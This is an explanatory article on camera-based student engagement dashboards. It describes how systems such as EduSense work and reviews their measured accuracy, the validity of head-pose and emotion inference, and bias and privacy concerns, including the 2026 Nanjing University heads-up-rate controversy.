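# Classroom cameras and student engagement dashboards: surveillance concerns and how learning analytics researchers respond

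## What is a camera-based engagement dashboard?

A camera-based engagement dashboard is a screen that summarises how involved the students in a room appear to be, using software estimates from video of the class. Some schools and universities have put such systems into ordinary classrooms, and research groups have built others to study teaching. A system typically has one or more cameras on the walls, a program that finds the people in each picture and works out where they are facing or what they are doing, a database, and a display for a teacher, a manager or the students themselves. The dashboards appeal as a source of feedback because a lecturer in a large hall cannot easily tell how many people are still following. Critics object that the equipment puts students under surveillance and can leave a stored record of each one's behaviour. The most recent dispute was at Nanjing University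 in November 2026.

The criticism fits some systems better than others, depending largely on engineering decisions that are not visible on the screen. Two dashboards may display the same percentage while one stores no data and the other stores a term's worth of data on every student.

### From click logs to cameras

Engagement dashboards belong to learning analytics, the collection and analysis of data about learners to understand and improve learning. The field's original definition, from 2011, covered the measurement, collection, analysis and reporting of such data. A task force of the Society for Learning Analytics Research, the field's professional body, has since revised it. *Reimagining Learning Analytics* (Manly, Divjak and colleagues, August 2026) gives the new definition, which adds interpretation, communication and the aim of producing insights that people can act on. The task force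 considers measuring engagement part of the field. It also lists multimodal learning analytics, which uses cameras, microphones or other sensors as well as data from software, as a subfield.

Early work in the field used only data from software, which was plentiful because online courses and educational games log every action a user takes. In *Multimodal Learning Analytics*, a 2022 handbook chapter, Ochoa warns of a "streetlight effect", named after the habit of searching where the light is good instead of where the lost object probably is. A researcher might estimate engagement from how often a student opens the course materials because the log contains that number, without strong evidence that the two are related. A human instructor would also consider what the student does in class, the quality of their work and their body language during lectures.

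Dillenbourg (2021) points out in *Classroom analytics* that when thirty pupils work separately on the same software in one room, the log does not record the teacher's interventions or conversations between neighbours. A pupil who turns away to ask for help may leave the same gap in the log as a pupil who is daydreaming.

Cameras are only one way to measure engagement. Researchers have also fitted chairs with pressure sensors, put skin-conductance bands on students' wrists and had audiences wear headsets that record brain activity. This equipment gives detailed signals, but somebody has to buy it, maintain it and persuade people to wear it. A camera in the corner covers the whole room without anyone in it having to do anything, which makes it both appealing and unsettling. However, it gives a poorer picture. Sümer, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multimodal Engagement Analysis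 from Facial Videos in the Classroom* that a laptop webcam films one face from a metre or two away, whereas a classroom camera films many faces at a distance, some of them hidden behind other people.

Moving to cameras does not by itself cure the streetlight effect, the tendency to measure whatever is easiest to record. Ochoa recommends first deciding what to estimate, then identifying the behaviours that would reveal it and the recordable traces they leave, and choosing the sensors last. A developer who starts from whatever a wall camera captures easily, such as raised heads, still has the same problem.

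### What engagement means, and how much of it shows

Education researchers use "engagement" to mean more than paying attention, which is its everyday sense. Most follow *School Engagement* (Fredricks, Blumenfeld and Paris, 2004), which divided the concept into three parts.

- Behavioural engagement is participation: following the rules, persisting with a task, concentrating, asking questions, joining in discussion or school activities.
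- Emotional engagement covers a student's reactions to lessons, teachers and school, among them interest, boredom, happiness and anxiety, and for some researchers a sense of belonging.
- Cognitive engagement is investment in learning: the willingness to make the effort that difficult ideas require, and the use of strategies such as planning, summarising and checking one's own understanding.

Fredricks and her co-authors admit that the parts of engagement overlap. "Effort", for instance, appears in definitions of both the behavioural and the cognitive part, although doing the work differs from trying to understand it. They also stress that engagement may be a passing state tied to one situation or a stable disposition that lasts for years.

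A camera can record some signs of engagement. Sümer and colleagues say that people can typically observe aspects of behavioural and emotional engagement from outside, while cognitive engagement consists largely of internal processes. They therefore use head direction to approximate behavioural engagement and facial expression to approximate emotional engagement, and do not try to capture cognitive engagement directly. Even the visible signs are ambiguous, because a student can listen to a talk without looking at the speaker, and one bent over a notebook may be paying close attention.

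What a dashboard measures as "engagement" is usually narrower than the word suggests. A figure taken from video covers a few minutes of outward behaviour and leaves out the part of engagement closest to learning.

### EduSense, step by step

EduSense, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, is a good example because its designers published both a detailed description and the source code. They wanted to help university teachers improve. Expert observers can give useful feedback on a lecture, but they are expensive, and an instructor typically gets one or two such visits a year. Ahuja, Kim and colleagues (2019) designed EduSense to supply the raw observations automatically and ran it in 22 courses over two semesters.

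Each room has two cameras that cost about $150 apiece, one at the front facing the students and one at the back facing the teacher. Both record high-resolution video with sound at 15 frames a second and send it over the campus network to a central server.

EduSense's server treats each video frame as a still picture. A program called OpenPose locates body points such as shoulders, elbows, wrists and nose and joins them into a stick figure, a process called pose estimation. EduSense discards figures that are implausibly large or small, then searches around each head for a face and marks points along its outline, eyes and mouth. A separate program sorts the sound into speech and silence.

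Small classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort cases into categories, then process the stick figures. The one for raised hands uses eight points: the neck, the chest, and both shoulders, elbows and wrists. For each of the 28 pairs of points, it calculates the direction and distance from one to the other. It divides every distance by the length from nose to neck, so that students in the back row, who look smaller on camera, produce similar numbers to those in front. A small neural network uses these numbers to classify the student's hand as raised or not raised. The team had first tried to recognise hands from the patch of image around each face, but neighbours' hands kept appearing in the patch.

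Other modules estimate whether a person is sitting or standing, has their arms at rest or folded or a hand on their face, and has their mouth open or is smiling, as well as how fast their body is moving. The software estimates where a head is pointing by comparing the facial points with typical human proportions and calculating the angle that would produce that view. The same calculation gives the person's rough position in the room, which the system can use to draw an overhead plan of the class.

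The system stores its results in a database as text and numbers, without images. The server can process live video at only one frame every three seconds to two frames a second, which produces about 250 megabytes for an 80-minute class of 25 students. If the server later processes the recording at the full 15 frames a second, the total rises to about 16 gigabytes, and the server then deletes the video. An institution can switch off this second pass, in which case the system never saves any image or sound.

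The display was the least finished part of EduSense in 2019. The team had an early web application in which instructors could look through data from their own classes, and planned others, such as a timer that shows how long the lecturer has talked without a pause. Other researchers have since built on the lower layers. *Edulyze*, for example, translates data from EduSense and two other sensing systems into classroom analytics.

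This chain does not produce an engagement score. EduSense detects hand-raises, postures and head angles, which Sümer and colleagues observe would be hard for a teacher to interpret by themselves. Estimating engagement takes a further step, which their study illustrates. They filmed lessons at a secondary school over a month and a half, and trained observers rated the engagement of 15 students continuously from the recordings. The team then trained classifiers to reproduce those ratings from head direction and facial expression. Such a program estimates the rating a trained observer would have given. Other groups have trained classifiers on students' own reports of their attention, and researchers have not agreed on which measure to use. The estimates match these measures only modestly well.

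Some Chinese systems display a simpler measure, the heads-up rate, which is the share of students whose heads are raised at a given moment. If the software finds 40 heads and 30 are up, the rate is 75 per cent. Nobody has to rate engagement, but whoever reads the screen has to interpret the figure, which falls whenever the class takes notes.

### Finding a face, following a body, naming a person

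Camera-based systems can perform several different operations, and a system may use some without the others. Public argument often treats every use of a camera as facial recognition.

| Operation | What it produces | Does it say who the person is? |
|---|---|---|
| Face detection | The position of a face in an image | No |
| Pose estimation | A stick figure of body points | No |
| Tracking | A number that follows one body from frame to frame | No, but it joins separate moments into one person's sequence |
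| Facial recognition | A match with a known or previously seen face | Yes, if the known face has a name attached |
| Emotion recognition | An inference about feelings or intentions from the face or other biometric data | No |

Emotion recognition does not require identifying students, since a program could count the faces it classifies as bored without telling one student from another. EduSense comes close to emotion recognition with its smile detector, which its designers describe as a trial of reading emotion from faces across a whole class. The detector itself registers only the shape of a mouth, and the inference about emotion begins when someone treats the smile as evidence of pleasure or interest.

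EduSense does not use facial recognition, but it does track bodies from one video frame to the next. The software gives each body a "person ID" by matching its stick figure to the one in the previous frame that is closest in position and proportions. The ID lasts only while the body stays in view, so it does not carry over from one class to the next. Young concludes in *EduSense*, a November 2019 Carnegie Mellon article, that the system cannot identify individual students.

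Ahuja and colleagues, who designed the system, acknowledge that its database holds the position of every body, so an instructor who remembers where people sat can match the data to names. They reply that this is no worse than being in the room, where anyone can watch anyone. That comparison is fair for a single glance but much weaker for the stored data. The database records the head angle and posture of 25 people several times a second, which no observer could remember, and unlike an instructor's memory it can be copied and searched. The risk is greater where students keep the same seats all term, since one seating plan would identify them in every session.

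Tracking is therefore the first step that produces data about one person, although that person is still unnamed. Facial recognition or a seating plan can supply the name. Attaching the same name to a series of sessions creates a behavioural profile, which is a stored record of estimates about an identifiable person's conduct, attention or attitude over time. A profile built from the EduSense measurements would contain, for each lesson, how often a student raised a hand, where their head pointed, how much they moved and smiled, and where in the room they sat.

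Profiles could include harsher judgements than these. Bidwell and Fuchs built what Sümer and colleagues believe was the first system for analysing classroom engagement. Three observers labelled each child in a third-grade class every 20 seconds, choosing from labels that included "resistant", "attention-seeking" and "aggressive". The researchers had filmed only one lesson, the number of examples per label was very uneven, and their software distinguished only three of the milder categories.

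### What the screen shows, to whom, and when

Designers can limit how far a system intrudes by choosing whether it reports on individuals, groups or the whole class. Fujii and colleagues, whose work Sümer and colleagues review, chose to report on individuals. Their software classed each student as head-up (looking towards the board or teacher) or head-down (reading or writing) and showed the teacher each student's result in colour.

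A group display instead divides the room into areas. Ahuja and colleagues sketched a heatmap, a plan of the classroom in which colour shows where students have raised their hands so far in the lecture. It might show that the back rows never take part. But Ahuja and colleagues also suggest that a lecturer could use it to pick out a student who has not yet contributed. Since each seat holds one student, the heatmap can easily identify individuals.

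At class level, the teacher gets one figure or a few for everybody together. For example, *Design and Implementation of an Automated Classroom Analytics System* by Baran, AlZoubi and Salazar Morales (2023) describes TEACHActive, a dashboard they built on EduSense to count raised hands and compare student with teacher talk. Normally the software makes an estimate for each student and then adds or averages the estimates. Dillenbourg describes a measure that avoids individual estimates. He, Raca and Kidzinski started from the observation that people who follow a lecture tend to turn their heads at the same time, because they are all watching the same moving teacher. This synchrony can be computed for a group but not for a single student.

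However, a dashboard may show only class-level data while its database holds data on individuals. EduSense stores data on each body, and its designers mention exposing only "class aggregates", such as the total number of hands raised, as a possible future change. A school that buys a class-level dashboard may therefore still have individual-level records, which a later software update could display.

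Dashboards also differ in who can see them. In EduSense, only a class's instructor can log in to see its data, much of which concerns the instructor, such as how much they talk, move about and face the board. Dillenbourg wants teachers to interpret any analytics because they know the context, for example that a pupil who seems to be struggling is ill or is helping a classmate. A manager who sees only percentages lacks this context and may blame the teacher for a low figure. The learning analytics community makes a related distinction, and Manly and colleagues treat management dashboards that compare departments or institutions as a different field, "academic analytics". Access rules can also change after installation. Using data for a purpose other than the original one is called function creep, as when a university collects data to help lecturers improve and later uses them to discipline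 students or rank staff.

A live display lets a teacher react during class, and Dillenbourg thinks a signal that the class has suddenly lost attention could help novices in particular. In 2019, EduSense took three to five seconds to record an event in its database, which its designers considered acceptable for a clock of the lecturer's talking time but less suitable for a live map of raised hands. Reports after class or at the end of term allow calmer reflection and draw on the more detailed second pass through the video. However, an end-of-term report requires the institution to keep data for the whole term, whereas a live figure can be discarded as soon as the teacher has seen it.

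## How well do the cameras measure engagement, and do the dashboards improve teaching?

A dashboard is only as good as its estimates of engagement, whether it reports on one student or a whole class, live or at the end of term. Several studies in real classrooms, usually with a dozen or so students, have compared such estimates with human judgement. The software does better than guessing, but it is weakest at spotting students who have stopped following, which is what teachers would most want it to do. There is much less evidence on whether dashboards improve teaching.

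### An early result from Tübingen

Sümer and colleagues' 2021 study is early, but few others document their method so fully. The team, based mainly at the University of Tübingen, recorded 47 classes, covering 128 pupils in grades 5 to 12 of a German secondary school, with the written consent of teachers and parents. Two cameras beside the whiteboard faced the class, and a third filmed the teacher from the back.

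Rating engagement by hand is slow, so the team analysed only 15 pupils, seven in grade 8 and eight in grade 12. It chose pupils who appeared in several recordings and were clearly visible on camera. The results would probably be worse for an ordinary class, where some pupils are harder to see. The analysis covers only 15- to 20-minute stretches when the teacher was leading the class.

Two raters watched the video and used a joystick to score each pupil second by second, from −2 (disturbing the lesson) to +2 (highly engaged and interactive), with quiet, passive behaviour near zero. The raters agreed fairly well (.77 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers averaged the two scores and divided the scale into low, medium and high engagement. The low band ran from −2 to .35, so it included pupils who were sitting quietly as well as those misbehaving.

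The method needed facial recognition because each rating described a particular pupil at a particular second, and the software had to match it to the right face to learn from it. Tracking could not do this, because a track ends when a pupil goes out of view, and pupils blocked one another from view and each appeared in about five lessons on different days. The researchers therefore selected sample images of each pupil and used a facial recognition program to compare every face in the video with them. Identifying the pupils also let the researchers train each classifier on all the pupils in a grade except one and test it on the one left out, so the scores show how well it works on pupils it was not trained on.

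The best classifiers reached AUCs of .620 in grade 8 and .720 in grade 12, where .5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. At .720, a classifier given one second of high engagement and one second of lower engagement would rank them correctly about 72 per cent of the time.

These averages hide how poorly the models detected low engagement. In grade 12, the raters had scored about 10 per cent of the seconds as low engagement. One of the better classifiers labelled only 9.9 per cent of those seconds correctly. It labelled 44.2 per cent of them medium and 45.8 per cent high, so it was over four times as likely to label them high as low. Sümer and colleagues acknowledge this failure and suggest that the shortage of examples may explain it.

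The team then adapted the classifiers to individual pupils. The software picked out the 60 seconds of a pupil's video that it had classified with the least confidence, and the researchers supplied the raters' labels for those seconds and retrained the classifier. This raised the AUC by .084 on average, with gains for individual pupils ranging from .03 to .29. The share of low-engagement seconds that the grade 12 classifier recognised rose to 18.5 per cent, which is still poor. The improvement suggests that people show interest and boredom in different ways. The drawback is that a personalised classifier works only if the system can tell whose face is in the picture. The team wanted a tool to spare education researchers from rating video by hand, and opposes its use for monitoring ordinary lessons.

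### What newer systems achieve

Research groups now have much stronger models to work with. Abdelkawy, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, describe a system that they tested on engineering lectures at the University of Louisville. It works in three steps:

1. The software cuts the video of each student into two-minute clips, and each clip into three-second pieces.
2. A vision-language model, which links images to text, assigns each piece one of 13 actions, such as listening, writing, yawning or playing with a phone.
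3. A language model receives the list of actions with their timings, together with what most classmates were doing, and classifies the student as engaged or disengaged.

The researchers used 455 clips of 11 students from three half-hour lectures. Experts in psychology and education had labelled 400 of the clips as engaged and 55 as disengaged. The system achieved an F1 score of .88, which combines precision (the share of the software's labels that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it finds). Because most of the clips showed engaged students, a program that answered "engaged" every time would have scored about .82.

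For the disengaged clips alone, precision was .52 and recall .53. The software flagged about 56 clips as disengaged, of which about 29 were, and missed about 26 other disengaged clips.

Abdelkawy and colleagues also tested the language model on actions that people had labelled by hand, which removed the vision software's mistakes. Precision for disengaged students rose only to .67 and recall to .69. Some students had been doodling on tablets, which looks the same in a list of actions as taking notes. Others were daydreaming, and the labellers had sometimes marked them as "listening" because they sat like listeners. Better cameras and newer models would probably recognise actions more accurately, but about a third of the flags were wrong even when people had labelled the actions.

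The system was also much less accurate on real behaviour than on staged behaviour. On 46 test clips of people acting out the 13 actions, the vision model was right 97.9 per cent of the time. In the real lectures, it labelled 67 per cent of the video correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model from 2025, scored 69.8 per cent.

*Can LLMs Reason About Attention?* (Platt, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at Virginia Tech and the University of Virginia in which software extracts stick figures and gaze directions from classroom video, then deletes the frames. A language model receives the coordinates one minute at a time, describes each student's posture and attention, and then condenses the descriptions into summaries of each five-minute segment and of the whole lecture. An hour of video takes about 2.7 hours to process on the team's single graphics card, so the system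 is suited to reviewing a lecture afterwards.

The pilot has not yet produced an accuracy figure. The team informally compared the summaries with recordings and found that they capture shifts in behaviour reasonably well. It is now running a formal validation with about 15 human evaluators. The team also reports a persistent error in which the model often labels a student who looks to the left as distracted when the student may be reading a second screen, because it cannot reliably determine how the room is laid out. Instructors also noticed "dead zones" where the system misread students or missed them.

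Some researchers infer concentration from behaviour without checking it separately. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Classroom Behavior Monitoring with YOLO*, trained detectors to recognise nine behaviours in video from the Banking Academy of Vietnam and conclude that concentration often drops notably towards the end of lectures. That is plausible, but the detectors recorded only a change in behaviour, and students also behave differently then because they are finishing an exercise or packing up.

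### Why webcam scores do not carry over to a classroom

Much research on engagement detection uses videos of people sitting at a computer. The best-known public collection, DAiSEE, contains 9,068 ten-second webcam clips of 112 people taking online lessons, each rated for engagement on a four-point scale. A score on DAiSEE therefore doesn't measure how well software would perform in a lecture hall.

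Cameras capture much poorer images of pupils in a classroom than in an online lesson. In the Tübingen recordings, pupils sat between two and ten metres from the camera, and a standard face-analysis program could process only 30 to 40 per cent of the faces in a class with high confidence. Behaviour also has to be interpreted differently, because somebody taking an online lesson should mostly be looking at the screen, while a pupil in a classroom should look at the teacher, the board, a notebook or a neighbour at different times.

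Only four of the 1,784 clips in DAiSEE's test set show the lowest level of engagement, so a model can do well without ever recognising it. Goyal, Shah and Rao (2026) report in *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* that models trained specifically on DAiSEE classify about 55 to 65 per cent of clips correctly.

Goyal and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models could do the same job without being trained for it. They gave five models a single frame from each of 300 DAiSEE clips and measured agreement with the human ratings using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The highest kappa was .10. When they examined the internals of one model, they found that it grouped frames by the student's identity and appearance, including the lighting and background, with all levels of engagement mixed in every group. The five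 models date from 2021 to early 2025 and were given only still frames, so newer models that can process the whole clip may do better.

The same models did much better on photographs of whole classes, where two of them reached a kappa of about .60. This seems to favour class-level dashboards, and Goyal and colleagues recommend that developers start from the whole scene. However, nobody had rated how engaged these classes were. The researchers calculated engagement from labelled behaviours, giving each student 3 points for a raised hand, 2 for reading or writing, 1 for leaning over the table and 0 for using a phone or bowing the head, and averaging the scores. A high kappa therefore shows that a model can reproduce this rule. More than half of the photographs fell into the top level, which requires at least three-quarters of the labelled students to have a hand up, and that is rare in lectures.

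Accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, classified 39 per cent of the class photographs correctly with a minimal prompt and 68 per cent with one that described the behaviours to look for.

### What a raised head can tell a teacher

A camera can measure the position of a head quite accurately. *一种头部姿态估计的课堂注意力参数分析方法*, a Chinese paper on calculating the heads-up rate, reports over 95 per cent accuracy at finding heads and 94.6 per cent precision at classifying which way they face. A vendor could quote these figures honestly even if the system was a poor guide to attention, because they measure only how well it detects heads and their direction.

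Researchers call this a problem of validity, meaning whether a measurement captures what people take it to stand for. Liu Hong (2026), in *大学课堂“抬头率”能说明什么？*, a newspaper essay on what the heads-up rate can show, argues that the same posture can accompany quite different states of learning. Students should look up while a teacher explains a concept, down while they annotate a text or work through a calculation, and sideways when they discuss the material with a neighbour, and they may do all three in one lesson. Liu accepts that teachers are right to watch faces and adjust their pace but, like Dillenbourg, stresses the context that a percentage leaves out.

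Guangming Daily's *大学课堂评价需要什么样的标尺？* (2026), an article on how universities should evaluate classes, reports that in one university's test the software misjudged the heads-up rate about 12 per cent of the time, mostly by treating students who were taking notes as inattentive. It also cites a review of 104 studies from 2000 to 2022 that put the average false detection rate in real classrooms at up to 41.5 per cent. The newspaper took both numbers from another outlet's article and does not explain how the researchers defined an error, so these numbers show only that mistakes are common.

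Judging people by the rate also changes what it measures. Gao Ming, a researcher at Liaoning University, told the newspaper that teachers warn students to raise their heads because the inspectors have arrived, and that students look up as the camera sweeps past. The rate then measures how well a class responds to being watched. A lecturer could also raise it by being entertaining. China Newsweek's *只有聊到交友、恋爱的话题，学生才会抬起头* (2026) takes its title from a complaint that students look up only when the conversation turns to friendship and dating.

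Visible behaviour is still some evidence of engagement. Sümer and colleagues mention an earlier study of 52 students in which software estimates of engagement correlated with the students' own reports after 40 minutes of teaching. Education Week's *Computers 'Read' Students' Faces to Measure Engagement* (2014) describes an experiment at the University of California, San Diego, in which students played difficult learning games on an iPad. Engagement scores based on their faces predicted their results on a later test better than their scores on an earlier test did. But these students were playing games on a tablet, and estimates that correlate with engagement across a group can still often be wrong for individual students.

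Researchers also have no perfect standard to check the software against. *What do we know about student attention in the classroom?* points out that attention is hard to measure reliably, whether by asking students or by watching them. A classifier trained to match a human observer's ratings also reproduces the observer's mistakes, such as rating a daydreamer who sits up straight as attentive.

### Reading emotion from faces

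Systems that estimate emotional engagement depend on more steps of inference. IEEE Spectrum reported on one from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology that analyses students' facial expressions in recorded lessons and summarises the class for the teacher. Interpreting its output, like that of EduSense's smile detector, requires assuming that an expression reveals a feeling and that the feeling is related to learning.

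In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a long review of the assumption that faces reveal feelings. They found only weak evidence that people who feel an emotion reliably make the expected face, or that the face occurs only with that emotion. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but most of the time they don't, and they also scowl when they are not angry, for instance when they are concentrating. The review also found that expressions vary with culture and situation. Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols pooled studies that had measured both feelings and faces, and reported in 2021 that the predicted expression accompanied the emotion in only a minority of cases.

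In a classroom, software could mistake a student who is scowling in concentration for an angry or unhappy one. The Tübingen results are consistent with the review. The network that supplied the facial-expression features classified only 58 per cent of its own test photographs correctly into seven expressions. In grade 12, the best classifier using expressions reached an AUC of .622, compared with .719 for the best one using head direction. In grade 8, the two performed about equally well.

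Some evidence is more favorable to the cameras. *Detecting Student Emotions in Computer-Enabled Classrooms* describes a test in a school computer lab with up to 30 students at a time, where software was "moderately successful" at detecting boredom, confusion, delight, frustration and concentration. The students were sitting at screens, so the cameras had a much better view than they would in a lecture.

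### Errors that fall on some students more than others

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of students. Classroom studies with 11 or 15 participants are far too small to compare boys with girls, or students of different ethnic backgrounds, so the evidence on these differences comes mostly from elsewhere.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong for at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men and for up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. In the same year, Lauren Rhue found that two commercial emotion-recognition programs assigned more negative emotions to Black professional basketball players than to white ones in their official photographs. The companies have since changed their products, and neither study involved students. But the studies show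 that a program can be accurate on average and much worse for a particular group, so programs need to be tested on each group separately. The researchers in the computer-lab experiment report that their detectors generalised across demographic groups, so large gaps are not inevitable.

Some differences in accuracy arise from the room or from a student's habits. Xu Gaoming, who studies higher education at Changzhou University, told Guangming Daily that accuracy falls for students at the back because a wide-angle camera captures them in fewer pixels. A student who fidgets may be bored or may be moving to stay focused, and a disability can affect posture, gaze or facial movement. If software wrongly flagged 40 per cent of attentive students who write notes by hand and 20 per cent of those who type, the students writing by hand would be wrongly flagged twice as often for the same attention. These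 errors would not cancel out over a term, because the same students would keep writing by hand.

### What 70 per cent accuracy does to a class of 30

Accuracy figures are easy to misread when most students are paying attention. In a hypothetical example, 6 students in a class of 30 are disengaged, and a detector is right 70 per cent of the time for both engaged and disengaged students.

| | Students | Flagged as disengaged | Not flagged |
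|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged | 6 | about 4 | about 2 |
| Engaged | 24 | about 7 | about 17 |
| Total | 30 | about 11 | about 19 |

Of the 11 or so students whom the detector flags, only 4 are disengaged, so about 37 per cent of the flags are right. A teacher who spoke to every flagged student would be wrong about most of them. This is because there are four times as many engaged students whom the detector can wrongly flag, not because it has become less accurate.

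The Louisville results show the same effect with real data. In the three lectures from the main course, 12 per cent of the clips showed disengaged students, and about half of the system's flags were right. Abdelkawy and colleagues then tried the system on another course with eight different students, where 35 per cent of the clips showed disengagement and 84 per cent of the flags were right. The system mislabelled about 7 per cent of engaged clips in both courses. The courses differed most in their share of disengaged clips, so precision measured in one class is a poor guide to precision in a class where students are more or less engaged.

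Reporting a single figure for the class avoids falsely accusing individual students, but the figure is still wrong. The detector in the example would show 38 per cent of the class as disengaged when the true share is 20 per cent, and only 46 per cent if the true share doubled to 40 per cent. A teacher could still learn something from a sudden change if the error rates stayed the same, but they would change if the class had just started taking notes.

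Software can also rate the class directly instead of combining estimates for individual students. *Toward Automated Classroom Observation* (Ramakrishnan, Zylich and colleagues, 2020) did this for the emotional climate of toddler classrooms, using 15-minute segments of video and sound. The system's scores correlated with those of trained observers at .55 for positive climate and .63 for negative climate, similar to the agreement between observers. The result supports measuring the whole room over a longer period, although climate is different from engagement. Work on engagement itself has concentrated on individuals, and *Attention-Guided Dual-Stream Learning for Group Engagement Recognition* (2026) still describes group-level engagement in physical classrooms as a significant research gap.

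### Do the dashboards improve teaching?

A rough measure could still be useful if it prompted teachers to think about their lessons. This is the idea behind TEACHActive, the dashboard that Baran and colleagues built on EduSense. Fifteen engineering instructors first attended two one-hour training sessions on active learning and tried out the interface. The team then ran the system in the instructors' classrooms for four weeks, with about three 50-minute sessions a week. After looking at their data, the instructors answered written questions about what they would change next time. In discussions afterwards, they said they had reflected on their teaching.

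This evidence is encouraging but weak. The study had no comparison group, and the instructors received training and reflection questions as well as a dashboard, so nobody can tell which of these made the difference. Instructors who reflect on their teaching also don't necessarily teach better, and the researchers did not measure what students learned. The dashboard showed counts of raised hands and talking time, which are much easier to get right than estimates of engagement.

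The closest thing to a controlled test of an engagement dashboard is a small study, *Investigating the Impact of a Real-time, Multimodal Student Engagement Analytics Technology* (2019), which compared two classrooms with the same teacher over a semester. With the technology, the teacher gave students more support while they worked, and the students were less bored. Because there was only one teacher, the dashboard's effect can't be separated from differences between the two classes or from the teacher's own enthusiasm. There appears to be no published controlled study showing that a camera-based engagement dashboard improves learning.

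Other kinds of automated feedback have been tested in larger trials. Demszky, Liu and their co-authors ran a randomised trial with 224 mathematics and science teachers in Utah, using feedback that software generated from sound recordings of their lessons. The feedback improved teachers' use of the questions it targeted, which probe pupils' thinking, but had no effect on other teaching practices. In interviews, some teachers valued the feedback, while others doubted its accuracy, worried about privacy or lacked the time to use it.

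In England, the Education Endowment Foundation's *Visible Classroom* trial covered 86 schools and 7,230 pupils. Teachers received transcripts of their lessons, a data dashboard and mentoring to improve their pupils' mathematics and reading. The foundation's summary includes an estimate of minus one month of progress, so the trial does not support the expectation that a dashboard will raise attainment. The trial did not use cameras to estimate engagement, but it shows how much work it takes to find out whether feedback helps.

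Universities that buy the systems sometimes claim more. According to He Tao (2026), one Chinese university announced that attendance had risen by 16 per cent and student attention by 14 per cent after it installed its system. He Tao's commentary, *壹快评｜大学课堂，“抬头”何须靠监控*, argues against relying on surveillance to make students look up, and does not explain how either figure was measured. If the attention figure comes from the monitoring system, it may show only that students had learned to keep their heads up.

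The cameras can also make teaching worse. Sixth Tone's *Heads Up! Can China's AI Classrooms Really Tell When Students Are Learning?* (2026) quotes Han Yanyan, a lecturer in southern China who found herself teaching in a monitored room in September. She had planned to get a new class talking about their social lives and their use of AI for homework. Instead she dropped her usual jokes, kept close to the textbook and repeatedly told the students to look at her.

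## What harms do critics describe, and which have been seen?

Shortly before 4 November 2026, Nanjing University, one of China's leading universities, told students that it would use its newly upgraded "smart classrooms" to record attendance in certain courses for a week. A screenshot from a classroom monitoring system then spread online, showing statistics on lateness, attendance and raised heads beneath pictures of a lecture hall. According to The Paper, a Shanghai news site, one teacher warned a class chat group that the attendance data would directly affect coursework marks and that students might even lose their exam result. In the argument that followed, people raised almost every harm that critics attribute to classroom cameras. There is good evidence for some of these harms and very little for others.

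### What is known about Nanjing

China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026), an English-language account of the dispute, lists the figures in the screenshot. Of the 159 students expected, the software counted 95 and marked 70 of them as late. It put the attendance rate at 59.75 per cent and the heads-up rate at 92.63 per cent, meaning 88 of the 95 people present had their heads up. The heads-up rate was high even with two-fifths of the class missing because it covers only people in the room. Many students in the picture had computers on their desks, so some of the raised heads may have been facing a screen.

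The university had spent about 31.5 million yuan ($4.7 million) upgrading 113 classrooms on its Xianlin campus. The tender's requirements included face detection, facial recognition, automatic head-counting and calculation of the heads-up rate. China Newsweek found that they also included automatic roll call, which requires software to identify each student, whereas an attendance rate can be calculated from a head count. China Digital Times also mentions software to flag "sensitive words" in class discussion.

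Students told reporters that nobody had asked for their consent. They worried that the university and its supplier would hold data on their faces, and some disliked having their heads monitored even by software that did not identify them.

On 4 November the university published a statement, which Science and Technology Daily reproduced. The university said it had upgraded the rooms to improve sound and video, stream classes between campuses and let students replay lectures. It planned to test automatic attendance counts that term as part of a routine mid-term check, and denied that attendance would count towards marks. It said that "without authorisation" the system did not collect faces or other biometric data in teaching, or recognise anyone's face. The university said it had also stopped counting raised heads, because students now learn in more varied ways in class. It added that the screenshot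 was taken in May, during an online teaching inspection at its Suzhou campus.

Wu Shuangjian, a commentator at Jimu News, replied that "no longer" counting raised heads implies that the system used to count them, and asked the university to explain why the tender had included facial recognition. The words "without authorisation" are also unclear, because the university did not explain who could give authorisation.

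State-run media were divided. Commentaries in The Beijing News and Beijing Youth Daily criticised the counting of raised heads. A government-backed platform that rebuts education rumours sided with the university in an article carried by China Education News on 6 November. The platform treated the screenshot as an old picture with a new caption, unrelated to the Xianlin upgrade, and complained that people were mistaking technical options listed in a tender for functions in daily use. But it also advised universities to tell staff and students beforehand what a system can do, what the data are for and whether there is an alternative.

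The university and its critics disagree about where the screenshot came from. But Suzhou is one of Nanjing University's campuses, so even by the university's explanation, its software was calculating heads-up rates in May and an inspector could watch the class from somewhere else. The reporting contains no evidence that the system recognised students' faces in class or that anyone lost marks because of it. The features requested in a tender may never have been switched on, and the teacher's warning shows only what one teacher told a class.

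Nanjing University's system is unusual mainly for the publicity it received. Caixin reported in *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (2026) that several universities already use such systems. Inspectors talk of the "three rates" (attendance, heads-up and front-row seats filled), and some add a fourth for interaction. According to China Newsweek, Jiangnan University is among the institutions that have made AI monitoring part of routine teaching inspections.

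### Individual scores in Hangzhou and Beijing

The best-documented cases of software scoring individual students come from Chinese schools in 2018 and 2019. Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School attracted attention first. In May 2018, Radio Free Asia's *High School Students in Eastern China to Get Facial Monitoring in Class* relayed a report in the official newspaper Zhejiang Daily that the school was testing a camera linked to facial recognition software.

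Sixth Tone's 2019 report *Camera Above the Classroom* describes how the system worked. Hikvision, a surveillance equipment maker, had built it to sort students' behavior into six categories, such as reading, raising a hand or lying on the desk, and their expressions into seven, such as happy, angry or scared. The software used these to give each student a score, which appeared on a screen on the classroom wall. A larger screen in the hallway showed each class's attention level, so that the whole school could compare classes.

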